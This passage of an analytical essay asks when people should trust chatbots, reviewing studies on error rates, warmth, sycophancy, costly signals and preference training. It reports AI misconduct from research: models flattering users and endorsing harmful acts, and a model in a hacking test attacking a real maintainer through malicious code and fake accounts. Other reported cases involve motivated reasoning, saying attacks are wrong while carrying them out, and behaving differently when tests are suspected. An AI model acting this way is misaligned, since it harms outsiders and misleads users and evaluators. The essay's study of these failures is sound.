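The lottery is a better example, because a ticket is so likely to lose that low probability can't explain why we deny that its holder knows it has lost. But it supports safety as a condition on knowledge rather than on reliance. Someone who doesn't know that their ticket has lost should still plan their spending as if it had. Similarly, it could be sensible to rely on a chatbot that was wrong once in a million answers, even if those errors could occur anywhere and its answers therefore didn't count as knowledge.

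Philosophers also disagree about safety. Stephen Hetherington argues that knowledge can include luck, which safety is meant to exclude. Pritchard notes an argument by Palermos that reliability, understood in some ways, implies safety, though he is sceptical of it. Someone might agree with Palermos because Chatbot A is right about medicines 100% of the time and Chatbot B 99%, so perhaps being safe only means being reliable on the kind of question at hand. Even then, Pritchard would be right that Ruth needs to know more than a chatbot's overall record.

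His comparison with human experts also needs more support. He says that experts who make honest mistakes are at least trying to tell the truth, while chatbots are not. But safety is about how easily a source could be wrong, whatever the reason. A well-meaning pharmacist at the end of a double shift could easily be wrong too. Showing that chatbots are less safe than she is requires evidence of how often and where they fail.

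### Current error rates

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from October 2026, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and has no penalty for declining to answer. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 67. It got 79% of the questions right, so it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. The test's makers removed questions that had become too easy for most models, so Ruth shouldn't expect the same error rate on everyday questions, but even the best model gives many false answers to hard ones.

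The same test measures how often a model that doesn't give a right answer gives a wrong one, rather than declining or answering partially. Judging by the figures, Fable 5.2 does this more than half the time. Versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes next with 8%, so a low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. But Ruth can usually tell when a model with a low rate doesn't know something, which makes that model more like Chatbot A.

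These differences suggest that Pritchard's conclusion about generative AI as a whole is too broad, because how easily a system could be wrong depends on the system and the question. But the differences don't show that the problem is disappearing. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. When Kalai and colleagues told four leading models of 2025 that declining to answer would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, all four still guessed so often that they would have scored higher by declining every question.

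### Knowledge without taking its word

Pritchard denies only that we can gain knowledge by simply trusting generative AI. He accepts that trusting it can be safe when we also have independent support for what it tells us.

Machine-checked mathematics shows how we can believe an AI system's answer without taking its word for it. In 2024 AlphaProof, a system built by Google DeepMind, solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Believing a solution just because AlphaProof produced it would mean taking the system's word, but the check makes this unnecessary, since it would reject a faulty step whoever or whatever wrote it. People still have to make sure that the statement in Lean matches the contest problem, but they can do this without reading the proof.

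Ruth has no such program, but she can check the answer about ibuprofen against the leaflet in the packet. The chatbot may still have helped by raising a danger she hadn't thought of. Advice is harder to check. *Credible LLMs* (2025) argues that reliability isn't enough for an adviser, because advice is supposed to give people reasons. This can help Ruth, since she can assess a reason herself instead of taking the chatbot's word. But the chatbot's reason for keeping her distance from Anna was that Ruth had carried more than her share, and it had learned that from Ruth. For independent support, she would have to ask someone else who knew how the sisters had divided the work, such as Anna.

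## What makes people trust a chatbot, and does it track how the chatbot behaves?

Ruth has no leaflet to check the chatbot's advice about Anna against, so she has to judge it largely by how the chatbot comes across. Psychologists have tested which chatbot features raise people's trust, and computer scientists have tested how models with some of those features behave.

Everett and colleagues distinguish perceived trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour, and point out that researchers measure them in different ways. Researchers may use a questionnaire to ask people whether a chatbot is reliable, or whether they would rely on it. They may also observe behaviour, such as whether people follow a recommendation, or how much money they give to an AI that then decides how much to return. Results from that game are hard to interpret because an AI system is unlikely to value money as a person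 does. The measures can also give different results. In one experiment, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but followed both about equally.

Trust also has at least two sides. Performance trust is confidence that a system does its job well, while moral trust is confidence that it is ethical and sincere. A user might have one without the other, such as when they think a chatbot is very clever but suspect that it says whatever will keep them typing.

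### Competence, friendliness and a human name

Over a few exchanges, how capable a chatbot seems affects people's trust much more than how friendly it seems. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) asked 115 people, with an average age of 21, to chat with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 of them, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence separately to a minimal, medium or maximal level. These participants had two exchanges with each of the nine combinations and rated them on seven-point scales.

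Trust rose by 2.3 points between minimal and maximal competence. It rose by only 0.6 between minimal and maximal warmth, and nearly all of that gain came by the medium level. Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, by 1.3 points, while competence had no significant effect on this. The other 57 people encountered versions that differed in empathy. Trust was about half a point higher for versions that showed an understanding of the user's state of mind, but not measurably higher for those that seemed to share the user's feelings.

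People ought to trust competent advisers more, but this result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the least competent chatbot was instructed to perform badly and people could presumably see that it did. Going from medium to maximal competence raised trust by only a third of a point. Most commercial chatbots are fluent and coherent, so people choosing between real products seldom face the contrast that affected trust most in the laboratory. Ruth's chatbot, for example, wrote her a clear, well-organised reply without having heard Anna's side.

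A human name and face may do little to make people trust a chatbot. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot was called either "David" or "bot#156", its picture showed either a person or a computer, and it wrote either in a friendly style or like a machine. None of these features, alone or in combination, significantly changed how much people trusted its competence or its goodwill. The human name didn't make the chatbot seem more human, and the friendly style did so by only 0.3 points out of seven.

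Yet people who found the chatbot more human also trusted it more. The correlation was strongest for trust in its goodwill, at 0.59. Reani and colleagues think the features affect trust indirectly, by changing how human the chatbot feels to each person. They may be right, since the features changed this feeling so little that any resulting effect on trust would have been hard to detect. But the correlation could also arise because people who already trust a chatbot are readier to describe it in human terms, or because some people give high ratings to everything. The conversation also followed on-screen prompts, so participants had little chance to get to know the chatbot.

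Showing people more of what a system can do doesn't reliably increase their trust either. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an assistant beside a post. For some it only summarised the post, and for others it also tagged topics and checked facts. Some people also saw a short explanation of its output. The extra functions made the assistant seem more versatile, but neither they nor the explanation reliably made it seem more intelligent or trustworthy. Everett and colleagues describe the broader evidence on explanations as mixed, although many designers hope that explaining how a system works will make people trust it.

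People also differ in how much they trust AI before they use any particular chatbot. Everett and colleagues report a review in which average trust in AI ranged from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. Extraverts and agreeable people tend to trust AI systems more. So some of Ruth's trust may come from her own disposition, regardless of how her chatbot behaves.

These experiments involved short encounters, so they can't show what months of friendly conversation would do. They do suggest that giving a chatbot a name and a smiling face doesn't reliably make people trust it. Warmth had a small effect in one experiment, which would matter if warm chatbots were also less accurate.

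### Training a model to sound warmer

To test this, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, to sound warmer (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, 2026). They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's answers to be more empathetic, informal and validating, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained the five models on the rewritten answers.

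The researchers checked whether the retrained models were warmer with a measure that compares how likely a text is to follow phrases such as "My friend said" and phrases such as "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer. The original and warm versions of each model then answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

On plain questions, warm training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. A model that originally got 20 out of 100 questions wrong would typically get 27 or 28 wrong after warm training.

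The gap depended on what else the user wrote. It widened to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 when they expressed admiration or deference towards the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the gap was 11 points, rising to 12.1 when they also expressed an emotion. In the researchers' example, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model corrects them, whereas the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

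The paper's abstract gives a much larger range, 10 to 30 points. The averages combine five models and four kinds of question, and some combinations did much worse than others. The increase also depends on the original error rate. In the statistical model behind the 7.43 figure, warm training multiplies the odds of a wrong answer (the number of wrong answers for each right one) by about 1.5. This would raise an error rate of 5% to about 7.5%, but an error rate of 35% to about 45%. Warm models did particularly badly when users expressed both feelings and false beliefs, so the largest increases in the abstract presumably come from such messages. The averages are a better guide than the abstract's range to the typical effect of warm training.

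The warm models mostly kept their scores in general knowledge and school mathematics, although the smallest model lost 8.6 points in general knowledge. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap to 6.99 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues also retrained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better, which suggests that the harm came from warmth rather than from retraining itself. Instructing the models to be warm, without retraining them, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

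### Is warmth to blame?

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes this explanation. The researchers retrained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with the answers rewritten to sound warmer and once with the original answers. The original answers harmed performance about as much as the warmer ones. For example, Llama's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% in both cases. The researchers attribute the declines more to the mismatch between long training conversations and the single questions on most tests than to the tone of the answers.

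But their retraining seems to have harmed the models' general abilities more than Ibrahim and colleagues' retraining did. One model's score in school mathematics fell from 82% to 55% after training on the original answers, whereas the warm models in the earlier study kept their mathematical ability. The two experiments may therefore have damaged models in different ways. The results from the cold models don't rule out harm from retraining, because learning to answer directly could improve accuracy enough to hide some of it. It would help to repeat the earlier experiment with the original answers unchanged.

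Other results from Shi and colleagues still leave warmth with some of the blame. They retrained the models on 4,803 examples that were closer to the test questions. When all the answers were warm, scores on misconceptions hardly changed. But on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true, all three models did worse, and one fell from 50% to 27%. Models trained to be warm only in emotional conversations did better on this test than those trained to be warm throughout. The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that warmth need not make a model less accurate, but that applying it to every conversation is risky. (How to choose the right tone is a design question.)

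All five models in the warmth study date from 2024, and companies use more elaborate training than the researchers did. The test questions also had clear answers, unlike most personal advice, although Ibrahim and colleagues found early signs that warm models affirm people too readily when giving such advice. They point out that people may rarely combine a personal confession with a factual question. If Ruth mentioned how worried she was about her father when she asked about ibuprofen, she did something like this.

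The study shows that warmth, which slightly raises trust in other experiments, can come with more mistakes. It did not measure how much people trusted the warm models, or show that anyone believed the mistakes.

### Taking the user's side

Myra Cheng and colleagues measured trust more directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. They first tested how often eleven models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, take the user's side. On requests for personal advice, human advisers had endorsed the person's actions in 39% of cases. The models' rate was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, which included faking a former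 supervisor's signature.

For the requests and the harmful actions, these figures count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, which were fewer than a third of a typical model's answers. The human rate of siding with the Reddit writers was zero because the researchers chose only posts where Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Reddit users may sometimes be too harsh, but a friend who sided with the writer in half of these quarrels would still not be very discerning.

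Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested the effects of such answers. In two, people imagined being the person in a quarrel whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, mentioned earlier, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the effect of the flattering replies compared with the critical ones, in points on seven-point scales (from 0 to 7 for trust).

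| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Performance trust | Moral trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.47 | +0.61 |
| Imagined quarrel, supposedly answered by a human or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.68 | +0.68 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.43 | +0.45 |

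In the live chats, flattery raised performance trust by about 8% and moral trust by about 9%. People also thought the flattering replies were better, and said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. Those who imagined a quarrel also wrote a message to the other person, which was the closest the experiments came to measuring what people would do. In these messages, 75% of the people who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

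The moral trust score combines six ratings, including how truthful, considerate and genuine the chatbot is. Supportive replies seem considerate, so people may have given the flattering chatbot a higher total without thinking it more truthful. But they often described it as "objective" or "fair", and an earlier version of the paper reports that they used such words about as often for it as for the critical chatbot. So they don't seem to have noticed that it was taking their side regardless. Everett and colleagues describe a related finding, that people are less likely to think an AI's unfair decision unjust if they benefit from it.

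The friendly tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to reconcile, which fits the weak effects of style in the investment experiment. This also suggests that Ruth should worry less about her chatbot's kindness than about whether it agrees with her for good reasons.

People trusted a reply more when they thought a person rather than an AI had written it, by 0.56 points for performance and 1.09 for morality. But flattery influenced them about as much in both cases. Someone could therefore sincerely say that they don't much trust chatbots, and still be more convinced after talking to one that a quarrel was their sister's fault.

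### A flatterer or a critic

An important weakness of these experiments is that the alternative to flattery was disapproval. In the live chats, the critical chatbot had instructions to treat whatever the user had done as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so its verdict, like the flatterer's, did not depend on the merits of the quarrel. If Ruth had carried more than her share, the critic would have given her worse advice than the flatterer.

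In the live chats, people trusted a chatbot more when it defended them than when it condemned them, which isn't very surprising and doesn't show that people trust a flatterer more than a fair adviser. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of that, because the critical reply there matched most outsiders' view. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people often took neutral answers as approval.

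*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did use a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people no more inclined to blame the other person, and no less able to see that person's point of view, than one with a neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues measured different things, asking people whether they were right and whether they would make amends, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But the newer result raises the possibility that much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found came from the critical chatbot pushing people towards an apology, and less from the sycophantic one holding them back.

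With longer use, a flattering chatbot had some effects even compared with a neutral one. In the largest of five main studies, 1,364 people either had no chatbot or discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks with one that flattered them, stayed neutral or challenged them. People with the flattering chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and were readier to act on the advice. They felt increasingly understood as the weeks went by, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

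By the end, people who used the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people who used the neutral chatbot. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people. They were no more certain of their own views than the neutral group. The effects are small, and three weeks is short compared with the months some people spend confiding in a chatbot.

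Another 500 people briefly tried all three kinds of chatbot, without labels, and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice. Some of the people who chose the flattering chatbot may therefore have known they weren't picking the best adviser. Ruth might also like talking to her chatbot without thinking it wise, but she would still be talking to it when she had to decide what to say to Anna.

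### When the more accurate chatbot is less trusted

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared accuracy and trust for the same four chatbots, all built on GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model than those in the warmth study. They instructed one chatbot to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one to flatter the user mildly, and one to flatter the user strongly. The fourth had no special instructions.

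The researchers first gave each version a test of common misconceptions in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The accurate version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the strongly flattering version 9%. Then 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the versions, and 198 others got feedback from one on emails they had written.

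People trusted the accurate version less than the ordinary one, and found it less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. But they didn't trust the flattering versions significantly more than the ordinary one, which limits what we can conclude from the earlier experiments. Ordinary chatbots already agree with their users a good deal, and adding more flattery may not increase trust much.

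But flattery didn't measurably reduce trust either, even in a version that was wrong more than nine times out of ten under pressure. With about fifty people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could have missed a moderate difference. Participants also had little chance to notice the problem, because they never saw the test, and a discussion of the four-day week has no correct answers to check against. In the writing study, the final emails were about equally good across versions.

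Trust may follow a chatbot's behaviour in some ways and not in others because some mistakes are easier to see. Everett and colleagues note that people quickly lose trust in a system after seeing it make mistakes, especially on tasks they consider easy. That fits the finding that competence had a large effect on trust when one version of a chatbot was visibly worse than another. A flattering chatbot's mistakes are harder to see, especially for the person it flatters. If the chatbot tells Ruth that a train leaves at nine and it leaves at eight, she will find out at the station. If it wrongly tells her that Anna has been selfish, she may take a month of silence from Anna as confirmation.

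Simply telling people about the problem may not be enough. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), which used several of the same measures as Cheng and colleagues, found that labels changed how people saw a flattering chatbot but not how much it swayed them. (What designers could do instead is a separate question.)

People don't always want an adviser to agree with them, though. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to identify the values that mattered most to 121 people, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. Suppose someone who cares a lot about family is deciding whether to take a promotion. The first adviser says to turn it down because being there is how you care for your children. The second also says to turn it down, but only to stay free for a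 bigger job later. The third says to take it because the money will help care for the family.

When people chose which of the three advisers to ask, 40% of their choices went to the one that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. The other two got about 30% each. The researchers inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire, so some people may already have preferred what this adviser recommended. Choosing whom to ask also isn't the same as trusting the answer. But the result suggests that a chatbot might be able to disagree with Ruth without driving her away, if it first showed that it understood why she was upset.

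Park and colleagues also asked people which adviser they would use for new tasks. People turned down all three advisers in 12% of cases when the task was a consultation, and in 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf. Many people seem more careful about letting an AI act for them than about following its advice. Ruth might well have refused to let her chatbot write to Anna on its own, but she sent its draft herself after changing two words.

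## Can seeming trustworthy be separated from being trustworthy?

In most of those experiments, people judged a chatbot by talking to it briefly. Whether Ruth should trust hers depends not only on how it comes across in conversation (its *manner*), but also on how it acts when tested (its *tested conduct*), how it would act in all the relevant circumstances, including untested ones (its *disposition*), and why it acts that way (its *reasons*).

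In people, manner, behavior when watched, behavior when unwatched, and motives can each be good while the next is bad. A charming accountant may do careless work. An employee may work hard only while the manager is watching. A shopkeeper may be honest in every situation he ever meets, but only because he fears losing customers.

"All the relevant circumstances" means those that could easily arise, not every conceivable one. People don't call a babysitter untrustworthy because she would abandon the children for ten million pounds. For Ruth's chatbot, the relevant circumstances include Ruth being in the wrong, or being tired and wanting to hear that she is right.

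### Signs that a cheat can't afford

We can't observe honesty directly, so we look for signs of it. Bacharach and Gambetta (2001), in *Trust as Type Detection*, treat trust as a problem of working out what type of person one is dealing with. In their example, a traveller in a departure lounge wants to post a letter and sees a woman in a tweed jacket who might look after his bag. He has to guess at her honesty from signs such as the jacket, but a thief who knows that tweed reassures people can buy a tweed jacket.

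One way to distinguish real signs of trustworthiness from fake ones, described in Beckert's *Trust and the Performative Construction of Markets*, builds on the work of the economist Michael Spence. Spence argued in 1973 that an employer can learn something about job applicants from a diploma only if good workers can earn one more easily than bad workers can. Similarly, a sign of trustworthiness is safe from imitation if showing it is worthwhile for trustworthy people but not for opportunists.

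A dealer who knows that his used cars are bad can't afford to offer a three-year guarantee, so offering one can be a sign of trustworthiness. In *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, Przepiorka and Diekmann work out that such a sign must cost more than a cheat would gain by abusing someone's trust once, but less than an honest person would gain from a lasting relationship. Suppose a cheat can make 10 from a single bad sale. An honest dealer makes 4 on each sale and has an 80% chance of selling to the same customer again each time, so he can expect to make 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 in total. If the sign costs 12, the honest dealer still comes out 8 ahead, while the cheat loses 2. If it costs 5, both still profit, so the customer can't use it to tell them apart.

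Przepiorka and Diekmann also tested the theory in laboratory games in Britain, Russia and Switzerland. Giving players the chance to send a costly sign did not raise overall trust, and lowered it under some conditions. They think this is because many players who could have profited from cheating were honest anyway. So the absence of a costly sign is not good evidence of dishonesty.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a sign is worth. Suppose half of all advisers are trustworthy. A certain sign appears in 90% of the trustworthy ones and 30% of the rest. If Ruth sees the sign, the probability that her adviser is trustworthy is

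(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Now suppose the untrustworthy advisers learn to imitate the sign, so that 90% of them show it too. The probability that an adviser who shows it is trustworthy becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.5, the same as before Ruth saw the sign. The sign no longer helps her, even though trustworthy advisers show it as often as before.

Beckert doubts that signs stay informative for long. Once people know which signs win trust, they put more effort into producing them. He also cites the economist Partha Dasgupta's point that a dishonest person may be able to spend more on signs than an honest one.

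### Kind words from a machine

If a friend writes Ruth a long, thoughtful letter about her father's illness, Ruth can tell that the friend spent an evening on it. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) argues that many social signals work this way because thought and attention are scarce, and that AI now lets anyone simulate them quickly and with little effort. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) lists three qualities that make a signal seem to demand something of the sender: it is hard to fake, others can verify it, and it involves some sacrifice. It argues that generative AI may undermine all three in written messages.

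Both papers are about people who might use AI to write to each other. The papers' argument applies even more clearly to a chatbot, because no person spent time writing its reply.

Confiding in someone can also be a costly signal. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) gives the example of people who disclose a stigmatising condition, which may harm their social standing. A companion app that tells a user about its own struggles with depression doesn't take this risk, because it has no reputation among friends or colleagues to lose.

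Apologies lose their value as evidence in a similar way. A person who apologises admits a fault to someone who may hold it against them, and often has to make up for it. A chatbot can apologise fluently whether or not it will do better next time, and may even apologise for a correct answer. If trustworthy and untrustworthy systems apologise equally often, an apology doesn't help Ruth tell them apart, and she is in the same position as someone whose 75% has fallen back to 50%.

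Seeing more of the same sign doesn't help much either. Two independent signs, each as informative as the one in the example, would together raise the probability from 50% to 90%. But a hundred kind replies from a chatbot instructed to be kind are closer to one sign than to a hundred independent ones.

Some pleasant behaviour can be evidence that a chatbot is untrustworthy. Suppose a chatbot has taken Ruth's side in each of her last ten quarrels. If 10% of trustworthy advisers and 60% of untrustworthy ones would have done the same, the probability that it is trustworthy falls from 50% to about 14%.

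Ability is harder to fake than good intentions, at least where someone can check the result. A system that can't do algebra won't get the right answer by sounding confident. What a system says can also be evidence of trustworthiness if it costs the company money. If a company earns more the longer people chat, it loses money when its companion regularly tells Ruth to stop and go to bed. A company that cared only about revenue would be reluctant to do that often, though it might allow an occasional "get some sleep" for appearances. Even then, the advice is mainly evidence about the company.

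### How preference training rewards appearance

A chatbot can acquire the signs of trustworthiness without anyone intending to deceive, whereas signalling theory usually concerns cheats who deliberately copy honest people. Hoverflies came to look like wasps without planning to, because birds tended to leave the most wasp-like ones alone. Preference training similarly reinforces whatever raters like, and raters can respond only to what they can see.

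In the common version of this training, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Suppose raters compare pairs of replies to messages like Ruth's, and when two replies are otherwise equally good, 70% of the time they choose the one that agrees with the user. By the formula given earlier, agreement then adds about 0.85 points to a reply's score. If considering the other person's side makes a reply look more careful, and this adds 0.5 points, a reply that agrees with Ruth and ignores Anna will score 0.35 points higher than one that questions Ruth and considers Anna. Raters will then prefer the worse advice about 59% of the time.

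Training can magnify this seemingly small bias. Makers usually adjust the model to earn high scores while penalising it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If the training works perfectly, it multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(gap / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With a gap of 0.35 and a β of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 33, so a model that was equally likely to give either reply before training will now agree with Ruth about 97% of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show how training can turn a slight preference among raters into something the model does almost every time.

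Models also seem to pick up what looks trustworthy to readers. Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, gave three small models 1,400 accounts of consumer experiences that readers had rated for trustworthiness. A simple statistical classifier could use the models' internal activity to tell the accounts readers trusted from those they didn't, with at best 62% to 67% accuracy, depending on the model. The study doesn't show that the models use this information when they write. But the ratings recorded how trustworthy the accounts seemed, and a model could learn to reproduce that appearance without learning anything about whether the accounts were true.

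Preference training rewards good advice when raters can recognise it. A rater who looks up the dose of a drug will mark down a reply that gets it wrong. With the quarrel, though, the rater has only Ruth's account, as the chatbot does. A chatbot's manner is therefore most likely to be better than its conduct when its advice is hardest for raters, and for Ruth, to check.

### What a model says and what it does

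An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, suggests that asking a chatbot directly what would be wrong is not a very good way to get past its manner.

In July 2026 UK AISI set Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

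The model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the moment just before it submitted the code to test whether this explained the attack. They gave the model a summary of its work so far, along with as many as sixteen pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue the task with simulated tools.

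After about four additions, the model answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But with all sixteen, it continued the attack or preparations for it in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

The answers and the attacks came from separate continuations of the same situation, so the model was more like a student who gives the right answer in an ethics exam but doesn't think of it at work than like someone who admits that something is wrong and then does it. Among the models that attacked in this experiment, the share of attacking runs with any explicit reasoning about harm to real people ranged from 11% to 57%.

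When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking he or she was not. For example, it concluded that an AI must be running the project because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but plenty of human programmers use Claude and keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified fifteen kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that would have allowed the model to continue. They call this a form of motivated reasoning. They suspect that training has favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish a task, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

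Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour.

A hacking exercise is very different from a conversation about a family quarrel, and the researchers don't claim that their findings extend to other situations. Still, Ruth might ask the agent that handles her father's bills whether it would be wrong to pay one without checking with her. If it says yes, she learns that it can recognise the problem when someone raises it, but she learns much less about what it will do after three hours of processing invoices, when paying one last bill would finish the job.

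### Good behaviour in a test

Watching what a system does is a better way to judge its trustworthiness than asking it. But a system with a bad disposition can still behave perfectly in a test, because the test may leave out the circumstances in which it would behave badly.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises that gave them opportunities to attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did, so by these results alone they are equally safe.

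When Opus 5.5 didn't go through with an attack, it mostly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often if attacking were easier.

Opus 5.5's record is also hard to interpret, because the newer Claude models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested, meaning whether they act as people intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. UK AISI has a related worry about its sabotage tests, that a sophisticated model might sabotage something only when it was confident of succeeding.

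Tests can also make a system look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Perhaps it would have been more careful if it had thought real people were involved. But Mythos 5 attacked a real person while treating them as simulated, so a model's belief that nothing is real does little to excuse its behavior.

A chatbot doesn't need to recognise a test for its results to mislead. A tester might describe a quarrel between two sisters in a tidy paragraph and get fair, balanced advice. Ruth types at one in the morning, upset, to a chatbot whose saved notes contain months of complaints about Anna. The test and the real conversation give the model very different text to work from, and it may respond to them differently. (How testers can deal with this is a question for later.)

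### If a chatbot always behaved well

Suppose someone closed all of these gaps. The chatbot gives Ruth good advice in every relevant circumstance, including when she wants flattery, when nobody is checking, and when bad advice would make the company more money. It never deceives her about what it is. Would it still lack anything it needs to be trustworthy?

One can argue that an AI that acted well in every circumstance would lack nothing that matters for trustworthiness. We care about people's motives largely because motives help us predict what they will do. We worry about an adviser who is honest only out of fear because he may stop being honest when he has nothing to fear. If we already knew that he would act well in every circumstance, knowing his motive would not help us predict his actions. John McCarthy defended computer therapists in the same spirit.

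Philosophers who think trust depends on motives, as Baier did, can answer that we value motives for more than predicting behaviour. Suppose Ruth discovers that an old friend has comforted her through every crisis because Ruth's father was paying her to, and that he had arranged for the payments never to stop. The friend would have kept behaving the same way, but Ruth has lost something. Someone could object that Ruth is hurt by the deception, which is itself bad conduct. Suppose instead that a chatbot advises Ruth and tells her openly that it doesn't care about her. It hasn't deceived her, but if she wanted someone to care about her, she still doesn't have that, and better advice won't provide it.

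This answer is convincing for friendship but much less so for advice about drugs. If Ruth only needs to know whether two drugs are safe together, the pharmacist's affection for her father adds little to a correct answer. Some philosophers would also deny that the perfect chatbot lacks care, because they think caring about someone is just a disposition to think and act in certain ways. If they are right, a system's disposition can't be completely separated from its reasons, although most philosophers would want to know about its inner workings as well as its outward behaviour.

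On Hawley's account, trustworthiness depends on commitments rather than motives. Kant had not committed himself to walking past for his neighbours' benefit, so they would have had no claim on him if he had stayed at home. Even a perfect chatbot might be like Kant, in that Ruth would benefit from its advice without anyone owing her that advice.

A defender of the argument could reply that a claim is useless if nothing ever goes wrong. Nothing would go wrong in the chatbot's own conduct, but Ruth could still lose the chatbot. The company might close the service or replace the model with a worse one, much as Replika's maker changed its companions overnight in 2023. Ruth would then need to complain to someone with a commitment to her, even though the old chatbot had always behaved perfectly.

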